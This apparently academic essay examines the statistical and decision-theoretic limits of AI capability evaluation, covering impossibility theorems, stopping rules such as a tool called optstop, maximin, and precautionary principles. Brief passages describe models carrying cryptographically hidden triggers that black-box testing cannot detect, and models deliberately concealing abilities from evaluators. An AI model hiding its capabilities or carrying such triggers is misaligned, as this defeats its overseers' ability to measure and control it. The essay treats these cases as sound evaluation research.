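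If we move one millionth of the probability in a three-peaked distribution into a narrow fourth peak, a sample of a thousand observations will contain nothing from the new peak with probability 0.999, so it will look like a sample from the original distribution. A very small change can always add a peak but cannot remove a substantial one. Donoho's method finds a lower bound by taking the smallest number of peaks among all distributions close enough to the sample to remain credible. The number of peaks in those distributions has no upper limit.

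Capability testing has a similar asymmetry. A model that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes, but evaluators need an upper limit to certify a model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper limit on a model's score on some measure of risk after release. To get that limit, testers elicit performance on a similar or easier task and extrapolate from it. Donoho's result suggests that this extrapolation needs an assumption that testers cannot get from the scores.

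Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved an earlier theorem about averages in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. It applies to a collection of distributions if each has a finite average, every possible average occurs, and any mixture of the distributions is also in the collection. A method that is certain to give a finite upper limit on the average for even one of these distributions can have almost no chance of giving a correct limit for another.

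Suppose a thousand observations are all zero. They might come from a process that always gives zero, or from one that gives a billion once in a million draws and so averages 1,000. A thousand draws from the second process will all be zero with probability 0.999. Replacing the billion with a trillion raises the average to a million without making the sample any less likely.

Chen (2023) works through the proof in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. The proof covers methods that decide after each observation whether to continue, as long as they are certain to stop eventually, so a cleverer stopping rule does not help. Chen notes that the same reasoning applies to the highest value a process can produce, which is closer to latent capability than an average is.

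Whether the theorem about averages applies depends on what the evaluator wants to limit. If the harm from a single misuse has no upper limit, an evaluator cannot use a record of harmless uses to limit the average harm per use without further assumptions. The theorem does not apply to a success rate, because a success rate must lie between zero and one. After a thousand independent failures, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%.

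That upper limit is valid, but it does not lower the worst-case posterior probability that the model is dangerous. When arbitrarily small success rates were possible from the start, the limit shows only that if the model is dangerous, the danger is hard to detect with these attempts.

Both theorems also assume that the statistician samples from the distribution they want to describe. AI testers often cannot, because latent capability includes what the model could do with prompts and tools that nobody has tried.

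The theorems concern guarantees that hold after a finite number of observations. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) used a weaker standard, under which a method must be wrong only a finite number of times as the sample grows without limit. By that standard, it is possible to tell whether a distribution has a single peak. An evaluator who calls a model safe until the first success would also meet it. If the detection rate is above zero, a success will come eventually, and the evaluator will be right from then on. But before the first success, the evaluator cannot tell whether the current verdict is correct.

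### Whether a tiny detection rate matters

It is natural to object that an ability which appears once in a billion attempts is hardly a danger. If people who misuse the model make the same kind of attempts as the testers, they will have just as little success. The numerical model can test this objection. Let N be the number of attempts after release, each with the same detection rate as before. The probability that the model is dangerous and at least one of these attempts succeeds is

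q × [1 − (1 − p)^N].

The worst case occurs at an intermediate value of p. When p is very small, the second factor is close to zero even though q remains close to the prior, and when p is large, q itself is close to zero. Testing does lower this worst case. With a 10% prior, a million failures and 10,000 attempts after release, the probability of a harmful success is at most about 0.04%, whatever the detection rate.

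The objection therefore holds if attempts after release resemble the tests and are far fewer. With 100 million attempts after release, the worst case rises to 9.5%, nearly the original 10%. A widely used model may well receive far more attempts than its testers could make, though only some of its users would want to do harm.

The objection also fails if someone finds a better technique. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) examines models whose behaviour depends on a hidden trigger that is rare in tests and common after release. When the expected number of tests that meet the trigger is around one or below, no evaluator who sees only the model's inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk after release. For example, if each test has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the trigger, the expected number in a thousand tests is 0.001.

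The paper also shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model could contain unsafe behaviour that someone with secret information can activate, and that no evaluator with a feasible amount of computing would have more than a negligible chance of telling it from a safe model. The result does not establish how often ordinary training produces such models, and a trigger for unsafe behaviour is not quite the same as a technique that brings out an ability.

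The detection rate can also be low because the model conceals what it can do. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), testing a model's behaviour gives no upper limit on its ability unless the model cooperates. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. Applying the same elicitation harder does not help against such a model, although a more discerning evaluator might. The paper predicts that when concealment survives elicitation, a larger budget for the tested model will not improve detection, but a larger budget for the evaluator can.

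Deliberate concealment is an extreme cause of very low success rates. Ordinary limits on a test can also produce them, as the smaller token budgets did in AISI's hacking tests, so the argument's first premise is more plausible than billion-to-one examples might suggest.

### Precision and sufficiency

Some stopping rules are designed for a narrower question than whether a model is safe. In August 2026 AISI released optstop, a tool that ends an evaluation once further trials would add little to the estimate of a model's performance. The tool tracks a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability, given the data and the statistical model. It does this for repeated attempts at one task and for a whole group of tasks.

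*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes two stopping rules. Under the precision rule, testing ends when the interval around the estimate is narrow enough. With the default 97% probability and a typical width limit of five percentage points, the estimate is precise to within about 2.5 points either way. Under the stabilisation rule, testing ends when the interval has almost stopped narrowing, even if it is still wide. If neither condition is met, the evaluation runs to the end of its planned budget.

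Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Nearly all had 2,000 planned trials. The full evaluations ran as usual while optstop recorded when it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the two results. Optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. On a scale from zero to one, stopping early changed the score by an average of 0.006 and never by more than 0.022. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model performs under a given set-up could therefore run far fewer trials and lose little accuracy.

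Stopping rules can miss rare successes, because a short run of failures can produce a narrow interval near zero before the first success appears. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that a single rare success "can be the whole point of the test". When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit. An interval that would normally need to be narrower than five percentage points must then be narrower than one. The tool also makes the stabilisation rule five times as strict.

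None of the nine settings used this safeguard, because even the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data in which 0.65% of trials succeeded. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated a success rate of 2.7%. With it, the tool continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Stricter safeguard settings used most of the 2,000 trials for little further improvement. However, Pilditch made the safeguard apply below 10% in this experiment instead of the default 1%, so the results support the mechanism more strongly than the default threshold.

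The safeguard helps testers notice an ability that their current method rarely reveals, but it cannot show that no other method would reveal it. A thousand failures narrow the interval around a success rate near zero but do not change the worst-case probability of danger. Pilditch's account is consistent with this, since it treats a stopping decision for a narrowly defined group of tests as a precise statement about one specific configuration.

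Suppose an evaluator divides the 10% prior probability of danger into two parts: an 8% chance that the model has a dangerous ability that plain prompting reveals in one attempt out of ten, and a 2% chance that it has one that only an untried combination of tools would reveal. After 200 failures with plain prompting, the 8% has fallen almost to zero, and the total probability of danger is about 2.2%. Another million attempts with plain prompts would not lower it further. Optstop would correctly end the plain-prompting test, even if the untried combination of tools would have revealed a dangerous ability on the first attempt.

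If the evaluator cannot defend the 2% figure, then in the worst case the whole 10% belongs to the untried tools. The evaluator then learns nothing about the danger from plain prompting, however precisely they measure its success rate.

*Frontier Lag* cites a 2024 study in which METR found that, on certain tasks where a model must act over many steps, changing the elicitation method affected measured capability much more than changing the model version. A credible interval from one method does not account for differences between methods.

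*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a model's average performance and the best it can do. Testers need large samples only to estimate the average. They may learn more about the best performance from a few long attempts in which a person steps in to deal with refusals, broken infrastructure or CAPTCHAs. Such help would be impractical across hundreds of tasks.

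Optstop can still help that search by freeing computing power. At the savings Pilditch measured, the budget for one full evaluation would cover between 2 and 37 shortened ones, and each could use a different elicitation method. Each method testers add removes one way a dangerous ability could stay hidden, but the worst-case posterior falls only if the evaluator can also bound how much of the danger only untried methods would reveal.

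## What maximin recommends: refusal at once, or testing without end

If the detection rate can be arbitrarily close to zero, failed attempts do not change the worst-case posterior. The evaluator's next step then depends on the available options and the exact form of the rule. The complaints that worst-case rules never let a model through and that they require endless testing are both fair, but they apply to different rules.

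### Refusing, certifying and never deciding

In the numerical model, the loss is 1,000 for certifying a dangerous model, 100 for refusing any model, and 0.1 for each attempt. An evaluator who plans to certify after n failed attempts can lose 1,000 + 0.1n if the model turns out to be dangerous. Refusing at once loses 100 whatever the model can do. A maximin evaluator therefore refuses without testing, and planning a longer series of tests only increases the worst-case loss from certifying.

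This result doesn't depend on tiny detection rates. Suppose the evaluator knows that the rate is 0.1 but has no prior for danger. If the model is dangerous, the earlier plan to certify after 52 failures has an expected loss of about 104.8, compared with 100 from refusing at once. If the model is safe, the plan's loss is 5.2 instead of 100. An evaluator who looks only at the worse case refuses at once, accepting almost 95 more loss if the model is safe to avoid about 5 more if it is dangerous. Any plan that could end in certification has the same drawback, because a dangerous model might pass the tests.

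If refusing carries a loss of 2,000 instead of 100, maximin favours certifying without testing, since the worst result is then a loss of 1,000. This recommendation comes from the losses rather than from a flaw in maximin. Certifying now leads to a smaller loss than refusing whether the model is dangerous or safe, so it *dominates* refusing, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes a consensus among decision theorists that decisions should respect dominance. An evaluator with these losses would certify even after a success, so no test would be worth running.

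Maximin can also lead to untested certification where a Bayesian would test. Suppose the evaluator has a fixed prior π, compares worst expected losses and cannot exclude any detection rate above zero. As the rate approaches zero, the tests catch almost nothing, and the expected loss from certifying after n failed attempts approaches 1,000π + 0.1n. With a 20% prior, this is at least 200, so the evaluator refuses. With a 5% prior, certifying at once has an expected loss of 50, so the evaluator certifies every model untested. An evaluator who knew the detection rate was 0.1 would test the same models, since the first attempt would reduce the expected loss by 4.5 and add only 0.1. The worst-case evaluator would have a reason to test only if attempts added no loss, because testing could then do no harm and might expose some dangerous models.

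| What the evaluator compares | Refuse at once | Certify at once | Certify after 1,000 attempts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome, refusal costs 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | Refuse |
| Worst outcome, refusal costs 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | Certify |
| Worst expected loss, 20% prior | 100 | 200 | 300 | Refuse |
| Worst expected loss, 5% prior | 100 | 50 | 150 | Certify |

Endless testing comes from a rule that doesn't compare losses. Suppose an institute tells its evaluators to test until the worst-case posterior is below 0.1% and then certify, with no option to refuse. With a 20% prior and a known detection rate of 0.1, they would need 53 tests that fail to find the capability. They would need 550 at a rate of 0.01 and 5,518 at a rate of 0.001. If the rate has no minimum, no number of failed tests is enough, because the worst-case posterior stays at 20%.

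This rule would not let the evaluators stop after a success, even though a success raises the posterior to 100%. The institute could add a provision to refuse at that point, and testing would then eventually end for every dangerous model with a detection rate above zero. But a safe model never produces a success, so the evaluators would test it forever. By the 10,000th attempt, they would have spent as much on testing it as they would lose by certifying a dangerous model.

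A maximin evaluator who counts the cost of testing would never continue elicitation without end, because refusing at once limits the loss to 100. Unlimited elicitation follows from a rule that sets a target for the posterior and ignores costs, while maximin leads the evaluator to certify nothing when refusing has the smaller worst-case loss. Under either rule, no number of failed attempts would change what the evaluator does.

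### Savage's ladder

Savage (1954), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, illustrated his charge of ultra-pessimism with a man about to use a ladder that may be defective. He would lose 1 unit by buying a new one. If he used the old one, he would lose 10 units through injury if it is defective and gain 1 if it is sound. If he wants to make his worst result as good as possible, he throws the ladder away, even if tests indicate that it is sound. Savage considered this absurd. The two losses have the same ten-to-one ratio as those from certifying a dangerous model and refusing it.

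The one exception is a test that a defective ladder could never pass. If the man uses the ladder only after it passes such a test, his worst result is a loss of 1, the same as from throwing it away. But if a defective ladder would pass once in a million times, his expected loss when the ladder is defective rises to 1.000009, and he throws it away again. A maximin evaluator is just as sensitive to the chance that a dangerous model passes.

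Savage took another example from the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. After watching many tosses of a coin, a person predicts the next one by naming a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the result, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. Naming one half always gives a penalty of exactly 0.25. If the coin is fair, any other number has a higher expected penalty, so the only way to guarantee an expected penalty of 0.25 or less is to name one half every time. That is therefore the minimax choice, even after a thousand heads in a row. The worst case is a fair coin, whose past tosses don't help predict the next one. By preparing for that case, the person gives up what they could have learned from the tosses if the coin is biased.

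Savage directed these objections at the rule that counts losses as they stand, and thought his own version, minimax regret, escaped them. But he regarded minimax regret too as a rule of thumb, acceptable mainly where the greatest possible shortfall is small. He thought the shortfall is often small because observation takes few resources.

Savage also described a manufacturer of paper napkins deciding how much to spend on quality control. The manufacturer can sample the napkins but doesn't know how the public will react to better or worse ones. If it is impractical to find out, Savage wrote, a strict application of the rule would put the manufacturer out of the napkin business. He thought that in practice people need personal probabilities for the public's reaction, even when they use minimax methods to check the product. Similarly, an evaluator can sample a model's responses to known techniques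 but not to those that somebody may find after release.

### When ignoring the evidence is optimal

Ignoring evidence sometimes makes sense, although Savage treated it as absurd. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern describe a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis. The doctor knows how common each disease is and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor has no idea which ones. Many doctors would ignore the address, and Grünwald and Halpern prove that this is the minimax choice.

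They assume that the doctor has no probabilities for how address and disease might be related, and that the set of distributions includes every possible relationship. They also assume that the loss depends only on the disease and the treatment, not on the address.

If the doctor picks the best treatment using only the frequencies of the diseases, the expected loss is the same under every distribution in the set. In one of those distributions, the address is independent of the disease, so no rule that uses the address can do better there. Therefore, no rule has a smaller worst-case expected loss.

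An evaluator's ambiguity set is narrower than the doctor's, because a success on a test proves that the model is dangerous. But if the detection rate is very low, the tests are almost as uninformative as the address, and the same reasoning applies. Without testing, the expected loss is 1,000π if the evaluator certifies the model and 100 if the evaluator refuses, so the evaluator can choose the smaller of the two. No plan that includes tests can guarantee a lower expected loss than that when the detection rate may be arbitrarily close to zero.

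Grünwald and Halpern did not conclude that people should generally ignore evidence. Once the doctor knows something about how the disease varies across the city, using the address may give a smaller worst case. Similarly, an evaluator with a 20% prior who could justify a minimum detection rate of 0.1 would go back to testing.

### When a cautious person pays to learn

People who choose by the worst case sometimes choose to learn first. Epstein and Ji (2019), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, study a version of Ellsberg's choice between a known and an unknown urn. Before betting, the person can pay c per unit of time for a noisy signal of the unknown urn's contents. The share of red balls in that urn is either α above one half or α below it, and the person's probability that red is in the majority lies anywhere between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2. A larger ε means more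 ambiguity.

The person declines to learn if (1 + ε)/2 is at or above a cut-off r, which solves

2 ln(r / (1 − r)) − 1/r + 1/(1 − r) = 2α³ / (cσ²),

where σ measures the noise in the signal. The left side rises with r, so a larger bias, a lower cost or a clearer signal raises the cut-off and makes learning worthwhile over a wider range of ambiguity. Above the cut-off, the person bets on the known urn at once.

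In Epstein and Ji's numerical example, a very small increase in ambiguity is enough to make the person refuse to learn. With α at one eighth, c at 0.01 and σ at 1, the cut-off for ε is 0.0488. If the probability of a red majority lies between 48% and 52%, the person watches the signal for about 0.6 units of time on average and then bets on the unknown urn. If it lies between 47.5% and 52.5%, the person doesn't watch the signal at all.

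The cut-off is this low because learning costs a lot relative to what the person could win. If the signal cost a hundredth as much, the same formula would put the cut-off for ε at about 0.94, and the person would learn even if the probability could be anywhere from about 3% to 97%. For any range short of complete ignorance, learning becomes worthwhile if its cost is low enough. No cost is low enough for an evaluator who cannot set a minimum for the detection rate, because Epstein and Ji's result assumes that the person knows how informative the signal is and is unsure only about the prior.

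In this example, greater ambiguity never shortens the sampling until it reaches the cut-off, where the person doesn't sample at all. Someone who starts sampling never ends up choosing the known urn. Epstein and Ji attribute this to the assumption that the unknown urn must have one of two equal and opposite biases. The person then learns nothing from a signal close to zero, so they are back where they began, when they preferred to sample. If a balanced urn were also possible, Epstein and Ji expect that some people would sample for a while and then choose the known urn.

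The known urn is much like refusal at a fixed cost, since its value doesn't depend on what the person is unsure about. Epstein and Ji also consider a problem with no such option, in which a statistician must accept one of two hypotheses. The statistician keeps sampling until one hypothesis has enough support even under the prior least favourable to it. This resembles the institute's rule with no option to refuse, but here sampling ends, because the statistician knows the strength of the signal and counts the cost of sampling.

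If every Bayesian with a prior in the set would stop and accept the same hypothesis, the cautious statistician does too. But when the two errors are equally bad, the statistician may stop even though all those Bayesians would continue. Each Bayesian is confident about how likely the next signals are, while the statistician allows that they may be uninformative and so expects less from them. So an evaluator who consults a panel of Bayesians with different priors, and tests for as long as they all advise it, may test more than a worst-case rule justifies.

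### Planning ahead and deciding afresh

Someone who chooses by the worst case may have reason to abandon a good plan halfway through testing, even if the plan provided for every result. A Bayesian who made a good plan before testing would have no reason to abandon it unless something unforeseen happened. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives a simple example. A woman has to predict whether an event will happen, knows that its probability is two thirds, and loses 1 if she is wrong. Before predicting, she sees a signal, but she has no idea how it relates to the event.

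If she makes her plan in advance, she does best to predict the event whatever the signal is, with an expected loss of one third. If she waits for the signal and updates every distribution in her set, the probability of the event could then be anything from zero to one, whichever signal she sees. Statisticians call this *dilation*. Her best protection is now to toss a coin, which gives an expected loss of one half. She can foresee this before she looks. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out that a person who decides in this way would accept an extra loss to avoid the information. In this example, she would accept up to one sixth.

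With its original losses, the numerical model produces no such reversal when the detection rate is unrestricted. An evaluator with a 20% prior refuses whether they plan in advance or decide afresh after a thousand failures. There is also no reversal under the original losses when the detection rate is known and the prior is uncertain. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) notes that if one state of the world is bad whatever a person does, someone who fears the worst behaves like a Bayesian with the prior that makes that state most likely. In the original model that state is danger, so if the detection rate is 0.1 and the prior lies between 5% and 20%, the evaluator acts on the 20% and certifies after 52 failures.

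A reversal appears if refusing incurs a loss of 100 only when the model is safe. This is a reasonable variation because withholding a safe model sacrifices its benefits, while withholding a dangerous one may sacrifice little. Suppose the detection rate is still 0.1 but the prior could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. The evaluator's best plan in advance is again to certify after 52 failures, with an expected loss of about 5.2 whether the model is dangerous or safe. A longer plan would do worse under the 5% prior because the extra tests would probably be wasted on a safe model.

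After 52 failures, the loss from running those tests is already incurred, and the main concern is the remaining danger. Under the 50% prior, the probability of danger is about 0.42%, so certifying has an expected loss of 4.2. One more attempt would reduce that loss by more than it adds. An evaluator who re-solves the decision problem after each result therefore continues to 66 failures. Calculated before any testing, this approach has a worst-case expected loss of about 6.4, compared with 5.2 for the original plan.

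Auster and colleagues analyse this pattern in a general model where a person waits for a breakthrough that can come in only one of the two states. They give the example of a biotech executive who keeps looking for proof that a drug works long after a Bayesian would have given up. Early on, the person fears searching in vain, but as the planned end approaches, they start to fear giving up on a drug that works. Someone who foresees this change may try to prevent it by stopping early, at a randomly chosen moment. A wider range of priors strengthens both tendencies, so a cautious person may search too long in one situation and decide too soon in another. But the search does end, because the person knows how quickly a breakthrough would come if one were possible.

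Grünwald and Halpern explain the disagreement between the two methods by imagining an opponent who chooses the distribution. Planning in advance protects against an opponent who must choose before the test results arrive, while deciding afresh protects against one who chooses after seeing them. The first case seems to fit most capability tests better, because a model's weights, and therefore its latent capability, are already fixed when testing starts. The second is partly apt if people who want to misuse the model can read the published results and concentrate on techniques the evaluators did not try.

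The two methods agree if the ambiguity set is *rectangular*, meaning that combining one distribution's probabilities for the test results with the beliefs that other distributions give after each result always produces another distribution in the set. Epstein and Ji enlarge the set until this condition holds. In the variation with priors from 5% to 50%, the enlarged set lets the evaluator use the low prior for the chance that the next attempt succeeds and the high prior for the danger that remains if it fails. The evaluator then plans from the beginning to certify after 66 failures. Epstein and Ji prefer this to a rule that leaves people working against their own later decisions. But enlarging the set cannot remove the distributions with tiny detection rates, so it cannot make failed attempts count when the original set has no minimum detection rate.

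### Whether refusal is simply the right response to ignorance

A defender of maximin could accept all of this and reply that nobody should release a model when they cannot put an upper limit on its abilities, and that may well be right. An advantage of refusing is that the loss is known, at least in the original numerical model. Grünwald and Halpern make a similar point in favour of ignoring evidence in their setting. A person who relies on the prior alone gets exactly the expected loss they predicted, so they cannot be too optimistic about their own performance.

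But if the evaluator refuses for this reason, the test results don't affect the decision. The evaluator would refuse before any testing, and would still refuse after a million attempts, using every known technique, had failed to elicit the hidden ability. The decision depends on the prior, the losses and the absence of a minimum detection rate. Announcing it as the result of an evaluation would mislead readers, who would naturally assume that the model had done something alarming. The decision is closer to a general ban on release, and its defenders should argue for it as such.

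This also gives developers less reason to test. Suppose one developer spends months on careful elicitation and finds nothing dangerous, while another does no testing. If the evaluator has the same prior for both models, both get the same refusal. Testing might still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as learning which safeguards a model would need, but it could not help either developer get a model certified.

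Ignorance about the detection rate does not by itself favour refusal. An evaluator who knows just as little about the rate, but whose prior probability of danger is 5% instead of 20%, certifies every model untested. To defend refusal on these losses, the evaluator has to justify a probability of danger above 10% with some evidence other than the tests.

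## Precautionary rules and the demand to rule out danger

A maximin evaluator ranks every option by its worst result. Many safety policies instead use a precautionary rule, which requires protection unless someone has ruled out serious harm. An evaluator can apply such a rule without assigning a loss to any outcome. The decision depends on who has to prove what, and how convincingly.

### What a precautionary principle requires

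Precautionary rules come largely from environmental and health policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as a motivating case. Regulators often disregarded possible harms of this kind until somebody proved a causal link, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe damage. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

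A stronger version came out of a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, attended by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists. They wrote that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if some causal links "are not fully established scientifically". They added that whoever proposes the activity, rather than the public, "should bear the burden of proof". This goes further than the Rio wording, which only removes an excuse for doing nothing, but neither version specifies how much proof is enough.

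Philosophers disagree about what kind of principle this is. Some treat it as a decision rule, usually maximin, but other rules can also be called cautious. Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that a chemical might save, though the lake might also recover without it or die in spite of it. Losing the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's side effects on land animals count as −5. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because the worst result is then −12, compared with −17 if the chemical is added. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because the result can then fall short of the alternative by at most 5, compared with 7 if the lake is left alone. Hansson considered leaving the lake alone the precautionary choice, but other writers have defended minimax regret as the better form of precaution.

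Others read the principle as a standard of evidence, under which regulators should prefer false alarms to missed dangers. Toxicologists, for example, set a limit for people by dividing the exposure that was acceptable in animal experiments by a safety factor, usually 100. Critics object that giving bad news more weight than good news distorts beliefs. Defenders reply that regulators aim to avoid harm, and that a safety factor is an assumption to act on until better information arrives, not a belief about the substance.

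On a third reading, the precautionary principle is a procedure that settles who must prove what before a decision, but not what the decision should be. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a company that bears the burden of proof must show that its product is safe to some agreed standard, not with absolute certainty as is commonly assumed. Bearing this burden gives the company a reason to gather information it might otherwise prefer not to have.

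### When nobody can rule danger out

Suppose an AI company adds safeguards to a model unless its evaluators have ruled out danger. If ruling out danger requires certainty, they can never do it. With a 20% prior probability of danger and a known detection rate of 0.1 per attempt, a thousand failed attempts leave the probability of danger below one in 10^46, which is still above zero. The company would add safeguards to every model, even though its tests work very well.

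If ruling out danger means bringing its probability below a stated level, such as 1%, evaluators can meet the standard when they know the detection rate. Without a minimum for that rate, the worst-case posterior stays at 20% however many attempts fail, and the company again adds safeguards to every model. If the company relaxed the standard to 25%, every model would meet it before the first test.

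Whether this matters depends on how much the safeguards add to the loss and how well they work. So far, the numerical model has included only certification and refusal. Suppose the company can also release a model with safeguards, which add 10 to the loss and prevent 95% of the harm from a dangerous model.

| Decision | Model is dangerous | Model is safe | Expected loss, 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
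| Certify without safeguards | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Release with safeguards | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A maximin evaluator would choose safeguards, and so would a Bayesian with a 20% prior. Safeguards have an expected loss of 20, which is lower than the 25.1 from the best testing plan for an evaluator who knows the detection rate is 0.1 but has no safeguards. Safeguards are better than unprotected release when the probability of danger is above about 1.1%, while refusal is better than unprotected release only above 10%. A company therefore needs much less evidence of danger to defend safeguards as the default than to defend a ban.

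The tests hardly matter in this example. Even if they showed that the model was dangerous, the company would not refuse to release it, since releasing it with safeguards would lose 60. At most, the tests could show that the safeguards are unnecessary and save the 10 that safeguards cost.

If the safeguards prevent only 30% of the harm, the expected loss from releasing with them rises to 150, and refusing is better. With a 20% prior, they must prevent at least 55% of the harm for release to be worth choosing over refusal, and a maximin evaluator would require at least 91%. Someone has to establish how much harm the safeguards prevent, usually by trying to break them. Failed attacks pose the same problem as failed elicitation, because the technique that would succeed may not exist yet.

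### Sunstein's objection and his partial defence of maximin

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. By the strong form he meant one that places the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Strict regulation, inaction and everything in between all create some risk to health or the environment, so the principle forbids them all. He thought people overlook this because they notice the losses from a new technology more readily than the benefits they would forgo, and because they neglect the side effects of regulation.

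Withholding an AI model carries risks too. It might delay a medical advance, or leave the defenders of computer networks without a tool for finding flaws. If evaluators had to rule out serious harm from withholding the model, they could not do it, just as they cannot rule out serious harm from releasing it.

The force of this objection depends on what counts as serious harm. The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a rule that excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level. If the evaluator sets that level at a loss of 500, the rule excludes only certifying without safeguards, but at a loss of 50 it excludes all three options in the table. Daniel Steel's version of the principle avoids this result with a consistency requirement, which bars any form of the principle that would also count against the precaution it recommends. He would first set a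 safety target, then adjust how much evidence of a threat is needed to trigger action until the principle meets this requirement. This prevents paralysis, but the evaluator then needs evidence that distinguishes the dangers of release from the dangers of withholding.

Two decades later, Sunstein (2024) partly defended maximin in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein thought AI might be an example, and doubted that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10% or 60%.

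He built on a proposal by Stephen Gardiner, who took his conditions for using maximin from the philosopher John Rawls. The person choosing must have no reliable probabilities, must care little for gains above what maximin guarantees, and must be in a position where the alternatives could lead to unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner also required the threats to be realistic. One of Gardiner's examples is a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. The first pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Taking the second seems sensible, since an extra $50 matters so little compared with being shot.

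Some economists object that only an infinitely risk-averse person would use maximin. Sunstein rejected this objection because it relies on probabilities that, by assumption, nobody has. Another objection is that the defence of maximin is trivial. If protection costs almost nothing, nobody needs a special rule to justify it, and if it costs a great deal, the condition about caring little for gains is not met. Sunstein also wrote that eliminating the worst cases from AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A society that paid to eliminate every conceivable catastrophe might have nothing left to spend on very bad outcomes with a 90% chance of happening.

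Sunstein therefore recommended asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. In the table above, safeguards reduce the worst loss from 1,000 to 60 and add a loss of only 10 if the model is safe, so they fit his conditions well. Refusal fits them less well because it gives up all the benefits of a safe model. Sunstein offered no rule for the hardest cases, in which a great deal is at stake on both sides. He still considered strong protective measures reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

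### Peterson's impossibility results

Peterson argued in 2006 that precautionary decision rules conflict with other principles of rational choice. Stewart (2024) restated and strengthened Peterson's two results in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

One result is that a precautionary rule with two clauses contradicts a principle that seems reasonable. Under the rule, we should choose the option less likely to end in catastrophe, and treat options as equally good if they are equally likely to do so. The principle is that, other things being equal, making a worse result less likely is an improvement. Suppose that two plans for releasing a model each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe. The first has a 90% chance of a very good result and a 9% chance of a mediocre one, and the second has those two figures reversed. The plans are equally good under the rule, but the first is better under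 the principle. A defender of precaution can escape the contradiction fairly easily by dropping the clause about ties, and Stewart acknowledges that some defenders would.

Peterson's other result applies to a weaker rule without that clause. It requires the safer option only if the other option is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe, neither chance is negligible, and the catastrophes are equally bad. Peterson showed that even this rule conflicts with a small set of conditions. The important one is the *Archimedean condition*, under which, if an ordinary outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some non-negligible reduction in the chance of catastrophe would exactly make up for it.

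Most critics attacked this condition. Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied that anyone who accepts the precautionary rule already denies that ordinary and catastrophic outcomes can be traded against each other, so Peterson had assumed something they would reject. He also objected that in many important applications people cannot compare all the outcomes. Steel doubted that anyone could say, without being arbitrary, how large a reduction would exactly compensate.

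Stewart showed that the conflict arises even without assuming exact compensation, a complete ranking of the options or complete comparisons of probability. He needs only one pair of options in which it is acceptable to choose the one that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. The contradiction is immediate because the precautionary rule forbids that choice. The theorem is useful mainly for showing how much a defender of the rule has to deny. If a rise in the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 2% counts as sufficient, the defender must deny that any benefit could justify it.

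Some people would accept that where the catastrophe is human extinction. It is much harder to accept in the numerical model, where a dangerous release loses only ten times as much as a refusal. Suppose an AI model has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and an extra measure would cut this chance to 2% but would itself cause a loss of 40. The expected loss is 50 without the measure and 60 with it. An evaluator who compares expected losses would skip the measure, accepting a higher chance of catastrophe for a lower expected loss, and so has given up the precautionary rule.

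The weaker rule has a further problem when the detection rate has no known lower limit above zero. At any rate above zero, releasing a model only if a thousand attempts fail carries less risk of releasing a dangerous model than skipping the tests, but the reduction is minute when the rate is tiny. If the reduction must be sufficient under every distribution in the ambiguity set, the rule does not apply and cannot help the evaluator choose between the two policies.

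Stewart suggests applying trade-offs first and precaution second. An evaluator would keep every option that has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set, then choose cautiously among those. With a 20% prior, no safeguards and no minimum detection rate, refusing passes the first step because it is the best option when the detection rate is tiny. If the second step is maximin, the evaluator refuses.

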